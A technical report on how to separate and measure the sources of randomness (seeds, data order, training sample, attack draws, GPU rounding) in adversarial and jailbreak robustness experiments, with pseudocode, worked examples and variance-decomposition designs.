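# Separating sources of randomness in robustness experiments: initialisation, SGD, training data and the attack

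## What can vary when a robustness experiment is repeated

A robustness experiment measures how well a trained model keeps giving correct or safe answers when its inputs are hostile or unusual, such as an image altered to fool a classifier, a photograph taken in fog, or a prompt written to get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. Chance affects the model's training at several points, and usually the test as well, so any single score is one of many that the same experiment could have produced. To find out how each source of chance affects the score, researchers vary them separately. They must also distinguish chance variation from deliberate changes to the experiment, because they use a new random seed and a new training algorithm to answer different questions.

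Suppose a team trains one image classifier with a new defence and another, the baseline, without it. Under attack, the defended model still classifies 52% of the test images correctly and the baseline 47%. A second team runs the same code with new seeds (a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator) and finds that the baseline does better. Several differences between the runs could explain this, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which did. The first team's defended model may have had lucky starting weights, or its baseline unlucky ones. The models may have been equally good, and the attack may have happened to search better in some runs than in others. The second team may also have picked a different thousand test images.

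*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports results for two defended classifiers, each trained four times with different seeds. Their accuracy under one attack averaged 43.1% and 39.2%, with standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.74 points. If seeds always had this small an effect, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about one point, and a five-point lead would almost never reverse with new seeds. The second team's result would then suggest a much noisier set-up, or a change in something besides the seeds.

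Some set-ups are noisier. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), eight seeds of one training method scored between 34.2% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, against 32.9% for the baseline. All eight beat the baseline, and the paper concludes that the gain does not come from a favourable initialisation. That is reasonable for the method's side of the comparison, but the baseline has only one figure, which could have come from a lucky or an unlucky run.

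### Four things that "robustness" can mean

Adversarial robustness is resistance to an attack that searches for a small harmful change to the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the standard formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts with a set of allowed changes, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. For each input, it takes the highest loss (the model's penalty for a wrong answer) that any allowed change can cause, then averages these worst cases over the data. A model is robust if this average is low.

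The corresponding score is robust accuracy, ideally the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing this share exactly is generally intractable (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so experimenters run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a weak attack misses some harmful changes and makes the model look more robust than it is.

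Certified robustness is measured with a verifier instead of an attack. The verifier, a program that reasons mathematically about the network, tries to prove that no change within distance ε alters the model's answer. An input counts as robust only if the proof succeeds, so the result is a lower bound on the model's robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, gave their verifier five minutes per input and found large differences in certified robustness between models that differed only in their seed. Their definition of robustness requires the model's answer to stay the same, but not to be correct.

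To measure out-of-distribution robustness, the experimenter tests the model without an attacker, on data that differ in some specific way from the training data, such as noisy images or images collected by another method, and takes the average score. A model can do well on this test and still do badly against an attack, because an average over corruptions is weak evidence about the worst case. Seeds affect this measure too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models from identical pipelines, trained with different seeds, could score alike on ordinary test data but behave quite differently on shifted data.

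The last measure is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get a safety-trained language model to comply. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses from each model to each prompt and recorded the share in which the model did not refuse. Unlike with the other three measures, a lower number is better.

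### The sources of randomness

A source of randomness is a part of the experiment whose value comes from a random draw. Most of the sources in training belong to stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the usual way of fitting a neural network. SGD starts from some set of weights and improves them in small steps. At each step it takes a small batch of B training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on those examples alone (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights the other way:

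new weights = old weights − (η / B) × (sum of the gradients over the batch)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Full-batch gradient descent does the same with all the training examples at every step.

SGD starts from the initial weights. Programs commonly draw these from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends on how many inputs each layer has. The data order is the sequence in which SGD processes the examples, and the program typically reshuffles them before each pass.

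The training sample is the particular set of examples used for training, out of all the sets that the same collection process could have produced. Replacing some of 50,000 training images with others of the same kind changes the sample, while reshuffling the images changes only the data order.

Training also has several smaller sources of randomness. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists random alterations of the training images, such as crops and flips; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and low-level graphics-processor software, which may give slightly different results each time it runs. Experimenters can't control this last source with a seed. They can only turn it off, which slows training.

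The attack is often random too. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the gradient attack of Mądry and colleagues, starts at a uniformly random point within the allowed distance of the original image. It then repeatedly changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss, moving the image back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. A restart runs the attack again on the same image from a new random point. The attack may succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

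Put together, the measured result R is a function of all these draws and of the inputs chosen for the test:

R = f(initial weights, data order, training sample, other training noise, attack draws, test inputs)

The idea of treating a score this way comes from work on ordinary performance. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) modelled a benchmark result as one realisation of a random variable that depends on choices such as the data sample, the initialisation, the data order and the search for good training settings. The paper did not measure robustness, so this report adds the attack draws to its list.

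Redrawing any of the first four arguments changes the weights that training produces. Redrawing either of the last two, the attack run or the set of test images, leaves the weights unchanged and changes only the measurement. A new set of test images can push measured robust accuracy up or down, but an unlucky attack run can only push it up, because the attack can miss harmful changes but any it finds are real. When a language model samples its responses at random, that sampling is also a measurement draw and belongs with the attack draws.

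In practice, it can be hard to tell whether randomness belongs to training or to testing. Many defences use adversarial training, in which the program attacks the training images and fits the model to the altered versions. The random starts of those attacks affect the weights, so they count as training noise, even if the same attack code later runs the test. Test inputs can also affect training. Le and Cao stopped each training run once accuracy on the test set reached a threshold, so a different test set could have stopped it at a different point and produced a different model.

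### A new draw or a new scheme

Everything so far concerns draws, the particular values that the sources take in one run. A scheme is the rule or distribution that produces a draw. A new seed changes only the draw, giving different initial weights from the same bell curve or a different shuffle under the same SGD. Widening the bell curve changes the scheme, as does replacing SGD with full-batch descent, which removes the data order.

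Running SGD with many seeds and looking at the spread can fail completely as a test of whether SGD matters for robustness. Suppose the training set has two points, (3, 1) with a positive label and (−6, −2) with a negative one, and the classifier is a straight line through the origin, set by two weights. With the standard logistic loss, every SGD step pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1), whichever point it uses. The steps add up without limit and eventually far outweigh the starting weights, so in the long run every initialisation and every data order lead to the same line.

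The optimiser can also vary. Sign gradient descent keeps only the sign of each part of the gradient, so here it always steps in the direction (1, 1). Coordinate descent adjusts only the weight with the largest gradient, which here is always the first, so it steps in the direction (1, 0). The table gives the smallest change that moves the point (3, 1) to the boundary, under three measures of size: the sum of the changes to the two coordinates (ℓ1), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) and the larger of the two changes (ℓ∞).

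| Optimiser | Final direction of the weights | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD or full-batch gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.50 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Suppose an attacker may move each coordinate by up to 2.25. The classifier trained with SGD still classifies both training points correctly for every seed, so its robust accuracy is 100% with no variance. The classifier trained with sign gradient descent misclassifies the attacked point (3, 1) for every seed, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Varying only the seed would therefore suggest that SGD has no effect on robustness, even though replacing it with sign gradient descent halves robust accuracy. Replacing it with full-batch gradient descent leaves robust accuracy unchanged. So whether SGD causes the robustness depends on which optimiser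 it is compared with.

The pattern in this tiny example holds for linear classifiers generally, as long as a line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, separates the classes. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for almost all such datasets SGD with a small enough learning rate converges to the same direction from any starting point, with batches drawn in any of the usual ways, and that full-batch gradient descent converges to that direction too. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, showed that gradient descent converges to the classifier most robust to ℓ2 changes, sign gradient descent to the one most robust to ℓ1 changes, and coordinate descent to the one most robust to ℓ∞ changes, again from every initialisation. These results describe the limit of endless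 training, and convergence to it is slow. In the analysis by Nacson and colleagues, squaring the number of steps only halves the bound on the remaining distance. Real runs stop long before the limit, so seeds can still affect their results.

Even batch size can be part of the scheme. It doesn't affect the final direction for SGD on these problems, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that it can for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Full-batch Adam ends in the same direction as sign gradient descent, but Adam with one example per step can end in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent if the data is suitably structured. Baek and colleagues did not run attacks, but the result of Faghri and colleagues implies that the two classifiers are most robust to different kinds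 of change.

Neural networks with more than one layer are harder to analyse. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, training that drives the loss to zero always ends in a non-robust network, even though robust ones exist. Making the network wider does not help, and in this setting neither does changing the seed.

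*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) trained a large practical network with full-batch descent instead of SGD and reached 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, matching a well-tuned SGD baseline. That figure is clean accuracy, measured without any attack. Two models with equal clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness, so the result doesn't show how replacing SGD affects robustness.

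Measuring robustness also involves choices, such as the kind of attack, its number of steps and the rule for deciding whether a chatbot refused. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that such choices can influence a benchmark's outcomes and make it hard to tell variation in a system's robustness from variation that the evaluation introduces. Rerunning the same evaluation with new seeds would not reveal the effect of these choices because they stay the same in every run, just as new SGD seeds could not reveal the effect of using SGD.

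### How robust a model is, and where it fails

R is an average, so it doesn't show which inputs a model got wrong. If two baselines each score 47% under attack, each fails on 53% of the images. They could fail on the same images, or their failures could overlap on as few as 6% of all images.

Repeated training runs can produce models that have nearly the same clean accuracy but disagree on many individual images. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times, letting every source of randomness vary. Accuracy averaged near 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, but pairs of models disagreed on an average of about 10.7% of the test images. Two models that are each wrong on a tenth of the images can disagree on at most a fifth, so this is more than half of the possible disagreement.

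Something similar happens under attack. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes models that differed in their initial weights and had similar accuracy and similar resistance to attack, but each model "has its own vulnerable spots". For the same image and the same attack, the harmful changes lay in different places for different models. The evidence is a plot over two randomly chosen input dimensions, so it illustrates the effect without measuring its size. Chang and colleagues measured the effect in language models and found that identically trained models break on different jailbreaks. A source of randomness can therefore barely change the overall score and still affect which attacks succeed, so weak points found in one copy of a model may not be present in the next.

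## How to control each source of randomness separately

Many training scripts set a single seed on the first line, and every source of randomness depends on it, so an experimenter cannot redraw one source while keeping the others fixed.

### Why one seed ties the sources together

A pseudo-random generator is deterministic. Each time the program needs a random number, the generator applies a fixed formula to its internal state to produce that number and the next state. The seed sets the first state, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, called a stream.

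Real generators have very large states, but a toy one is enough to show the problem. It produces each number by multiplying the previous one by 5, adding 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 16. Seed 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. Suppose a script uses one number to initialise each of a model's four weights, then shuffles three training examples, A, B and C, by giving each the next number in the stream and sorting the examples by their numbers. The weights use 6, 1, 8 and 11. The examples get 10, 5 and 12, so SGD visits them in the order B, A, C. If the model gains a fifth weight, that weight uses the 10, the examples get 5, 12 and 15, and the order becomes A, B, C. The seed is still 7 and the experimenter meant to change only the architecture, but the data order has changed too.

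If dropout draws from the same generator as the shuffle, switching it off changes every shuffle after the first. Changing a shared seed redraws both the initial weights and the data order, so the resulting spread can't be attributed to either one alone.

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a 163-million-parameter language model several times with the same seed, making one change to the recipe each time. One of the changes added bias terms to the attention layers. He points out that the extra terms altered the initial weights and also left the random number generator in a different state when training began, so the shared seed did not keep the randomness the same. He was measuring loss on test data without any attack, but a comparison of two architectures under attack has the same problem.

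### A separate stream for each source

Researchers can control each source separately by giving it its own random number generator and saving the important draws to disk so that later runs can load them.

1. Draw the training sample and save it as a list of example identifiers. Each position in this list is a slot.
2. Draw the initial weights and save them to a file, which every run loads.
3. Save the data order as a list of slot numbers, with one shuffled list for each pass through the data. Because the list refers to slots, replacing one example leaves all the others at the same step of training.
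4. Seed the random crops and flips by pass and slot. An image then gets the same crop in a given pass whatever the data order, and however many worker processes load the data.
5. Seed dropout by step number. In adversarial training, seed the random starts of the training attack by pass and slot, separately from those of the final test.
6. At test time, seed the attack by test input and restart. For a language model, seed the sampling of responses by prompt and response number.

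In pseudocode:

```
stream(source, draw, position):
    return a new generator seeded with SHA-256(source, draw, position)

draws: sample 1, init 3, order 8, augment 5, dropout 2, attack 4

# once, before any training
sample  = choose 50,000 examples with stream("sample", 1)
weights = initialise the model with stream("init", 3)
for each pass p:
    order(p) = shuffle the slots with stream("order", 8, p)
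save sample, weights and order

# every training run
load sample, weights and order
for each pass p, for each batch of slots in order(p):
    for each slot s in the batch:
        augment the example in s with stream("augment", 5, (p, s))
    take one SGD step, with dropout from stream("dropout", 2, step)

# every test
for each test input i and restart r:
    attack i with stream("attack", 4, (i, r))
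```

To redraw only the data order, the experimenter changes its seed from 8 to 9. Some dependence between the sources remains however the code is written. For example, when the data order changes, the same dropout pattern at step 100 is applied to different images.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose training outsiders can replay step by step. One random generator chooses which collection of text supplies the next document, and others shuffle the contents of each collection. They seeded each shuffling generator using SHA-256, a standard hash function, which turned the collection's name into a short fingerprint. They avoided Python's built-in hash because it gives different values each time a program starts. They also fixed the order before dividing the data among processors. Ordinary data loaders divide the data first, so changing the number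 of processors changes the batches.

The initial weights are worth saving as well as the seed, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. In the same work, Donaghy and colleagues solved this with a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, without a running state. For initialisation, loading saved weights solves the problem with less work.

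Two different architectures can't load the same file of initial weights, but the layers they have in common can start from the same values. When Thomas changed his model to reuse its input layer as its output layer, he first created all the weights as before, then discarded the old output layer, so the remaining weights should have matched the baseline's. Seeding each layer by its name would be a more general way to do this.

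An easier way to partially separate the sources is to set the seeds again after creating the model. The first seed then controls the initial weights and the second controls the randomness in training, which in Thomas's case was mainly dropout. Across three runs with the same initial weights and different training seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0087. Across three runs with different initial weights and the same training seed, it was 0.0121. He concluded that the initial weights caused most of the noise and thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that the small number of runs explained the result. That is much too confident, because if the two sources had equal effects and the losses were normally distributed, three runs of each would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about a third of the time.

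### Checking that the separation worked

A script can look correct and still leave a source of randomness uncontrolled, so the experimenter should compare runs directly. The simplest way is for each run to log hashes of its initial weights, its list of examples and its first few batches. If two hashes match, the underlying data are almost certainly bit-for-bit identical. Hashing some batches from the second epoch also helps, because a stray dropout call may leave the first shuffle unchanged and alter only later ones.

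The check must confirm that the sources the experimenter held fixed match across runs and that the one the experimenter redrew differs.

| Source redrawn | Must match the reference run | Must differ |
|---|---|---|
| None (same-seed rerun) | Everything, including the final weights | Nothing |
| Initial weights | Example list, batches, augmentations | Initial weights |
| Data order | Initial weights, example list | Order of the batches |
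| Training sample | Initial weights, order of the slots | Example list |
| Attack | Trained model, test inputs | Starting points of the attack |

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, reported a failure of the second kind. They trained a visual question-answering model with three seeds and gave the standard deviation of its benchmark accuracy (they did not measure robustness). The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but a configuration error kept it from controlling the data loader's shuffle, so all three runs saw the same batches in the same order. Hashing the first batch of each run would have exposed the error within seconds, because all three hashes would have been identical.

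Liu and Wu disclosed the error in an appendix. They call their spread a lower bound on the full seed variance and expect it to widen "modestly" with proper shuffling, but they had not rerun the experiment to check. The spread is not strictly a lower bound, because three runs give a very rough estimate and the one data order they used may make the model unusually sensitive to its initial weights. They propose adding one line that resets all the generators just before training. This would make the shuffle vary with the seed, but it would again tie the shuffle to the other sources of randomness, so the new spread would still not show how much the data order contributes.

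The strictest check is the same-seed rerun, which repeats a whole training run with every seed fixed. When Thomas reran his baseline on a different machine more than a month later, the test loss matched to six decimal places and the weights were identical bit for bit. His code had seeded only the Python, PyTorch and GPU random number generators. That had not been enough in an earlier project, where he adapted an existing language model to classify text and also needed three settings that force the software to use repeatable calculations.

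If a rerun gives identical results, the randomness is fixed, but its effect may still be large. When Thomas changed the seed from 42 to 67, the loss fell by 0.038, a bigger improvement than three of the six helpful changes to his recipe had produced.

If a rerun doesn't match the original, you can find where the two runs diverged by comparing hashes taken during training. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the full training state at every step, which added about six seconds per step. For most experiments, a hash at the end of each epoch would locate the divergence closely enough.

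### Differences that no seed controls

If a rerun still differs when the seeds are set correctly, the cause is usually rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

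A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. In some operations the threads add their partial results to a single memory location in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. At first this changes only the last digits of a gradient. But every SGD step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the difference can grow over thousands of steps.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) described two other causes in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. Several worker processes may prepare the training data in parallel, and if the program takes batches as they become ready, the data order changes even though the shuffle has a fixed seed. The software may also choose between kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. It times several on first use and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs.

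Their experiments used software from 2020 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but few others have compared the two kinds of noise so directly. They trained six image classifiers 16 times each with no control over randomness and 16 times each with all seeds fixed, and repeated this with various versions of the software. All their results are for clean accuracy. For LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the best and worst uncontrolled runs were 90.4 points apart, because four of the 16 barely learned anything. Fixing the seeds cut the gap to 1.2 points. For WideResNet-28-10, the largest network, fixing the seeds made almost no difference. The gap was 2.8 points without fixed seeds and 2.9 with them, and the standard deviation was 0.8 without and 0.7 with.

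The initial weights and data order may still affect the larger network, despite this result. A rounding difference may be enough to change the course of a run, which may then end up about as far from an identically seeded run as a run with new seeds would. In that case, an experimenter who redrew only the initial weights would see a standard deviation of about 0.8, and could easily blame the weights for variation that would have appeared anyway. This problem was not widely known in 2020. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered the team's survey, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that runs with fixed seeds could differ.

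In a follow-up, *DEVIATE*, Pham, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to adversarial training. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against FGSM, an attack that changes the image in a single gradient step, and ran each configuration eight times with every seed fixed. ResNet32's accuracy under FGSM averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points and a gap of 5.1 points between the best and worst runs. For a wider network, the gap was 1.1 points.

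The models behind these figures were not robust, so the figures are not evidence that robustness itself varies between same-seed reruns. Under PGD, which takes many steps, the models' accuracy was below 0.1%. ResNet32 also scored higher under FGSM (93.6%) than on unaltered images (87.8%). True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is free to leave the image as it is. The networks had apparently learned to defeat FGSM, a weak attack, and the 5.1 points measure how much their success against it varied between reruns. Rounding and scheduling can therefore change a reported attack score by several points, but the case study can't show how much they change the robustness of a robust model.

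In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) trained 100 copies of a graph network, which classifies the items in a network of links, with identical starting weights and fixed seeds. They then attacked the copies and ran them with the order of addition either fixed or left to vary. Under a PGD attack of moderate strength, the models classified an average of 326 out of 500 items correctly in both cases, so letting the order vary during testing had no visible effect on the average. But the standard deviation across the 100 copies was 9 items, or 1.8 percentage points, even when the test was repeatable. Since the seeds were the same, this variation presumably came from rounding during training.

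The paper is better known for a larger figure, a fall in accuracy of up to 4.6%, which does not come from ordinary reruns. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran other calculations on the same GPU and searched for a workload that changed the order of addition in a harmful way. In the setting for which they quote 4.6%, their table shows a fall from 316 correct items to 303, which is 2.6 percentage points.

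### Making the calculations repeatable

To remove this noise, experimenters have to fix the order of every sum, stop the software from choosing kernels by speed, and make the data loader deliver batches in a set order. Deep-learning libraries offer a deterministic mode that covers much of this, but usually only for one kind of machine. Yang (2026) notes in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that two kernels can each be perfectly repeatable and still give different results, mostly because they add in different orders. Changing the GPU can also alter the result, because the specialised circuits that multiply matrices accumulate their sums in ways that depend on the chip's design (*Hawkeye*, 2026). All the runs in a comparison should therefore use the same model of GPU and the same software versions.

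On a single type of hardware, repeatable computation can now be nearly as fast as ordinary computation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for running language models with repeatable kernels that reach 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library on recent GPUs. This covers running a model, as in an attack or a jailbreak test, but not training one. Training that gives identical results on different hardware has been much slower. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that it takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch. *CertiSum* (2026) reports that training with four-bit numbers gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

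Lower precision, though, changes the training scheme. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit numbers to limit their costs, and when they trained the same architecture on the same data in the same order with ordinary 16-bit software, the training losses slowly drifted about 0.2 apart. None of these 2026 systems came with a test of adversarial robustness, so we can't assume that models trained this way are as robust as those trained normally. An experimenter who adopts such a system should use it for every run, including the baseline.

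The alternative is to leave the noise in and measure it. The experimenter repeats the whole run several times with the same seeds and reports the spread in robust accuracy as a separate source of randomness. If redrawing the initial weights produces no more spread than these reruns do, the experiment hasn't shown that the initial weights matter. The experimenter has to measure this noise for each set-up because its size differs between kinds of model, including the image generators and language models discussed in later sections.

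## Experimental designs and what each one measures

Once each source of randomness has its own seed, the experimenter can choose which sources to redraw between runs. Two sound experiments on the same kind of model can lead to different conclusions about whether the initial weights affect robustness, because they redraw different sources and so measure different quantities.

Suppose that training has only two possible initialisations and two possible data orders, all equally likely, and that the four combinations give these robust accuracies:

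| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation A | 40% | 60% |
| Initialisation B | 60% | 40% |

Changing either the initialisation or the data order alone always moves the result by 20 points. But the average is 50% for each initialisation and each data order, so an experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that neither source has any effect. This is an extreme case of an interaction, in which the effect of one source's draw depends on the draw of another.

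In the next table the effects of the sources are additive, meaning that the sources don't interact. Initialisation B adds 10 points whatever the data order, and data order 2 adds 20 points whatever the initialisation.

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation A | 40% | 60% |
| Initialisation B | 50% | 70% |

### Main effects and total effects

The variance of a set of results is their average squared distance from the mean. It is 100 for the interacting table, where every result is 10 points from the mean of 50, and 125 for the additive table. Two quantities describe how much of the variance involves a particular source. In their formulas, R is the result, X_i is the draw of source i, E is an average, Var is a variance, and the vertical bar means "with these draws held fixed".

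main effect of X_i = Var(E[R | X_i])

Each draw of source i has an average result, taken over all the draws of the other sources. The main effect of source i is the variance of these averages. It is also the amount by which the variance of the results would fall, on average, if every run used the same draw of source i.

total effect of X_i = E[Var(R | all sources except X_i)]

The total effect of source i is the variance that remains, on average, when all runs share their draws of every other source. To calculate it, we hold the other sources fixed, redraw i repeatedly, and take the variance of the results. We then repeat this with other held draws and average the variances.

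| | Interacting table | Additive table |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of initialisation | 0 | 25 |
| Main effect of data order | 0 | 100 |
| Total effect of initialisation | 100 | 25 |
| Total effect of data order | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of all results | 100 | 125 |

In the additive table, the main effects add up to the whole variance, and so do the total effects. In the interacting table, the main effects add up to nothing and the total effects to twice the variance. To see why, split each result into parts:

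R = overall mean + initialisation part + data-order part + interaction part

The initialisation part is the amount by which that initialisation's average differs from the overall mean, and the data-order part works the same way. The interaction part is whatever is left. If the sources are independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

Var(R) = V_init + V_order + V_both

The main effects are V_init and V_order, so their sum leaves out V_both. The total effects are V_init + V_both and V_order + V_both, so their sum counts V_both twice. With more sources, the sum of the total effects counts each interaction once for every source involved in it. The sum of the main effects is therefore at most the total variance and the sum of the total effects is at least the total variance, with equality only when there are no interactions.

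These rules depend on the sources being independent. *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global* (Tarantola and Saltelli, 2011) makes the same assumption in its recipe for estimating both quantities. Giving each source its own seed, rather than sharing one seed across them, ensures independence.

### Vary-one designs

In a vary-one design, the experimenter redraws one source and holds all the others. Here are two blocks of such a design, in which the initial weights vary:

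| Block | Run | Initial weights | Data order | Attack draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | p |
| 1 | 2 | B | 1 | p |
| 1 | 3 | C | 1 | p |
| 2 | 4 | D | 2 | q |
| 2 | 5 | E | 2 | q |
| 2 | 6 | F | 2 | q |

The variance within block 1 is a conditional variance, which measures the effect of redrawing the weights when the data order is 1 and the attack draws are p. It may be quite different when other draws are held fixed. Suppose one initialisation gives 50% with either data order, while another gives 40% with one and 60% with the other. The variance due to data order is then 0 if the first initialisation is held fixed and 100 if the second is. The total effect of the data order is the average of the two, 50. Averaging the variances of many blocks, each with newly drawn held values, estimates the total effect, which is defined as the expected value of these conditional variances.

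Most experimenters use only one block. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviewed 415 papers on randomness in training with few labelled examples, excluding adversarial robustness. The most common strategy was to fix the other sources at a single setting, and only a few papers repeated this at several settings and averaged the results. One block is enough when the held draw is also fixed in practice. For instance, if everyone fine-tunes the same released model, only the variance conditional on its weights matters to them.

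In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how misleading a single block can be, though they measured F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, rather than robustness. In one experiment, they gave the language model Flan-T5 a few labelled sentences in its prompt and asked it to classify other sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They redrew the order of the labelled sentences ten times while holding everything else fixed, then repeated this at 100 different fixed settings. The standard deviation of F1 averaged 0.87 points across these settings, but it was 3.01 at the single setting they used for comparison. It was 2.24 when every source varied, so an experimenter who used only that one setting would have thought that sentence order mattered more than everything else together. Pecher and colleagues argue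 that such accidents explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether language models are sensitive to the order of examples.

Their "contributed standard deviation" approximates the square root of the total effect, since it averages the spread from one source over many fixed settings of the others. It is slightly smaller unless the spread is the same at every setting, because they average standard deviations instead of variances. They also calculate the mean result at each fixed setting and take the standard deviation of those means, which they call the "mitigated standard deviation". Its square measures the variance that the other sources produce without the one under study. For sentence order, the squares of the two figures were 0.76 and 3.72, which add up to 4.47. This is nearly all of the variance across the same runs, 4.62, as expected.

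Pecher and colleagues then subtract the mitigated figure from the contributed one, divide by the overall standard deviation, and call a source important if the result is positive. They take a positive score to mean that the source contributes as much as all the others combined. This interpretation is only safe when the sources don't interact, because the contributed figure includes every interaction involving the source and the mitigated figure includes none of them. In the interacting 2 by 2 table, both the initialisation and the data order get a score of 1, although neither can contribute more than the other.

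If the sources' effects are additive, at most one source can score above zero, because only one can account for more than half of the variance. In the Flan-T5 experiment, three sources scored between 0.56 and 0.64: the split of the data into training and test sets, the selection of training sentences to label, and the selection of labelled sentences for the prompt. Redrawing any of these changes the sentences in the prompt, which probably explains why all three scored highly.

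Readers can also use the definitions to check results, because a total effect can't exceed the total variance. For prototypical networks, a method for learning new categories from a few examples, Pecher and colleagues reported a contributed standard deviation of 3.23 for data order on the film-review task, but an overall standard deviation of only 0.94. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The two sets of runs probably didn't draw their data orders in the same way. The figure of 3.23 is better evidence of a mismatch between the experiments than of the importance of data order, which Pecher and colleagues took it to confirm.

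The variance in every vary-one block includes the noise between same-seed reruns, so the experimenter has to subtract the variance of a set of those reruns to find how much the redrawing added.

### Share-one designs

A share-one design does the opposite. The experimenter trains models in pairs, keeps one source the same within each pair and redraws everything else:

| Pair | Run | Initial weights | Data order | Attack draws |
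|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | p |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | q |
| 2 | 3 | B | 3 | r |
| 2 | 4 | B | 4 | s |

If some initial weights are better than others on average, the shared weights will tend to raise or lower both results in a pair, so the two results will be correlated. Their covariance across pairs equals the main effect of the shared source.

The proof is short. Call the two results in a pair R and R′, and let m(x) be the average result when the shared source has draw x. Once x is fixed, the two runs have nothing else in common, so they are independent and the average of their product is m(x) × m(x). Averaging over x and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

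Cov(R, R′) = E[m(X_i)²] − (E[m(X_i)])² = Var(m(X_i)) = Var(E[R | X_i])

which is the definition of the main effect. In the interacting table, two runs that share initialisation A can each score 40% or 60%, and knowing one result doesn't help to predict the other. The covariance is 0. In the additive table it is 25.

Dividing the covariance by the total variance gives the correlation between the paired results, and this correlation is the main effect's share of the variance. Rerun noise is independent between the two runs, so it doesn't add to the covariance, but it makes the estimate less precise. With few pairs, the estimated covariance can be negative, although the true main effect cannot.

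The members of a pair can differ in everything except the shared draw and its consequences, so the method works even for a source that takes as much compute as pretraining a language model, a case which a later section describes. The experimenter can also do the reverse and share every source except one. The covariance then equals the total variance minus the total effect of the redrawn source.

### Full factorial designs

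In a full factorial design, the experimenter chooses several draws of each source and runs every combination:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Data order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | run 1 | run 2 | run 3 |
| Initial weights B | run 4 | run 5 | run 6 |
| Initial weights C | run 7 | run 8 | run 9 |

Each row varies only the data order, and each column varies only the initial weights. The average variance within rows therefore estimates the total effect of data order, and the average variance within columns estimates the total effect of initial weights. The variance between row averages gives the main effect of initial weights, and the variance between column averages gives the main effect of data order, after correcting for chance differences between averages of a few runs. The remaining variance comes from interactions and rerun noise. Separating them requires running each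 combination at least twice with the same seeds.

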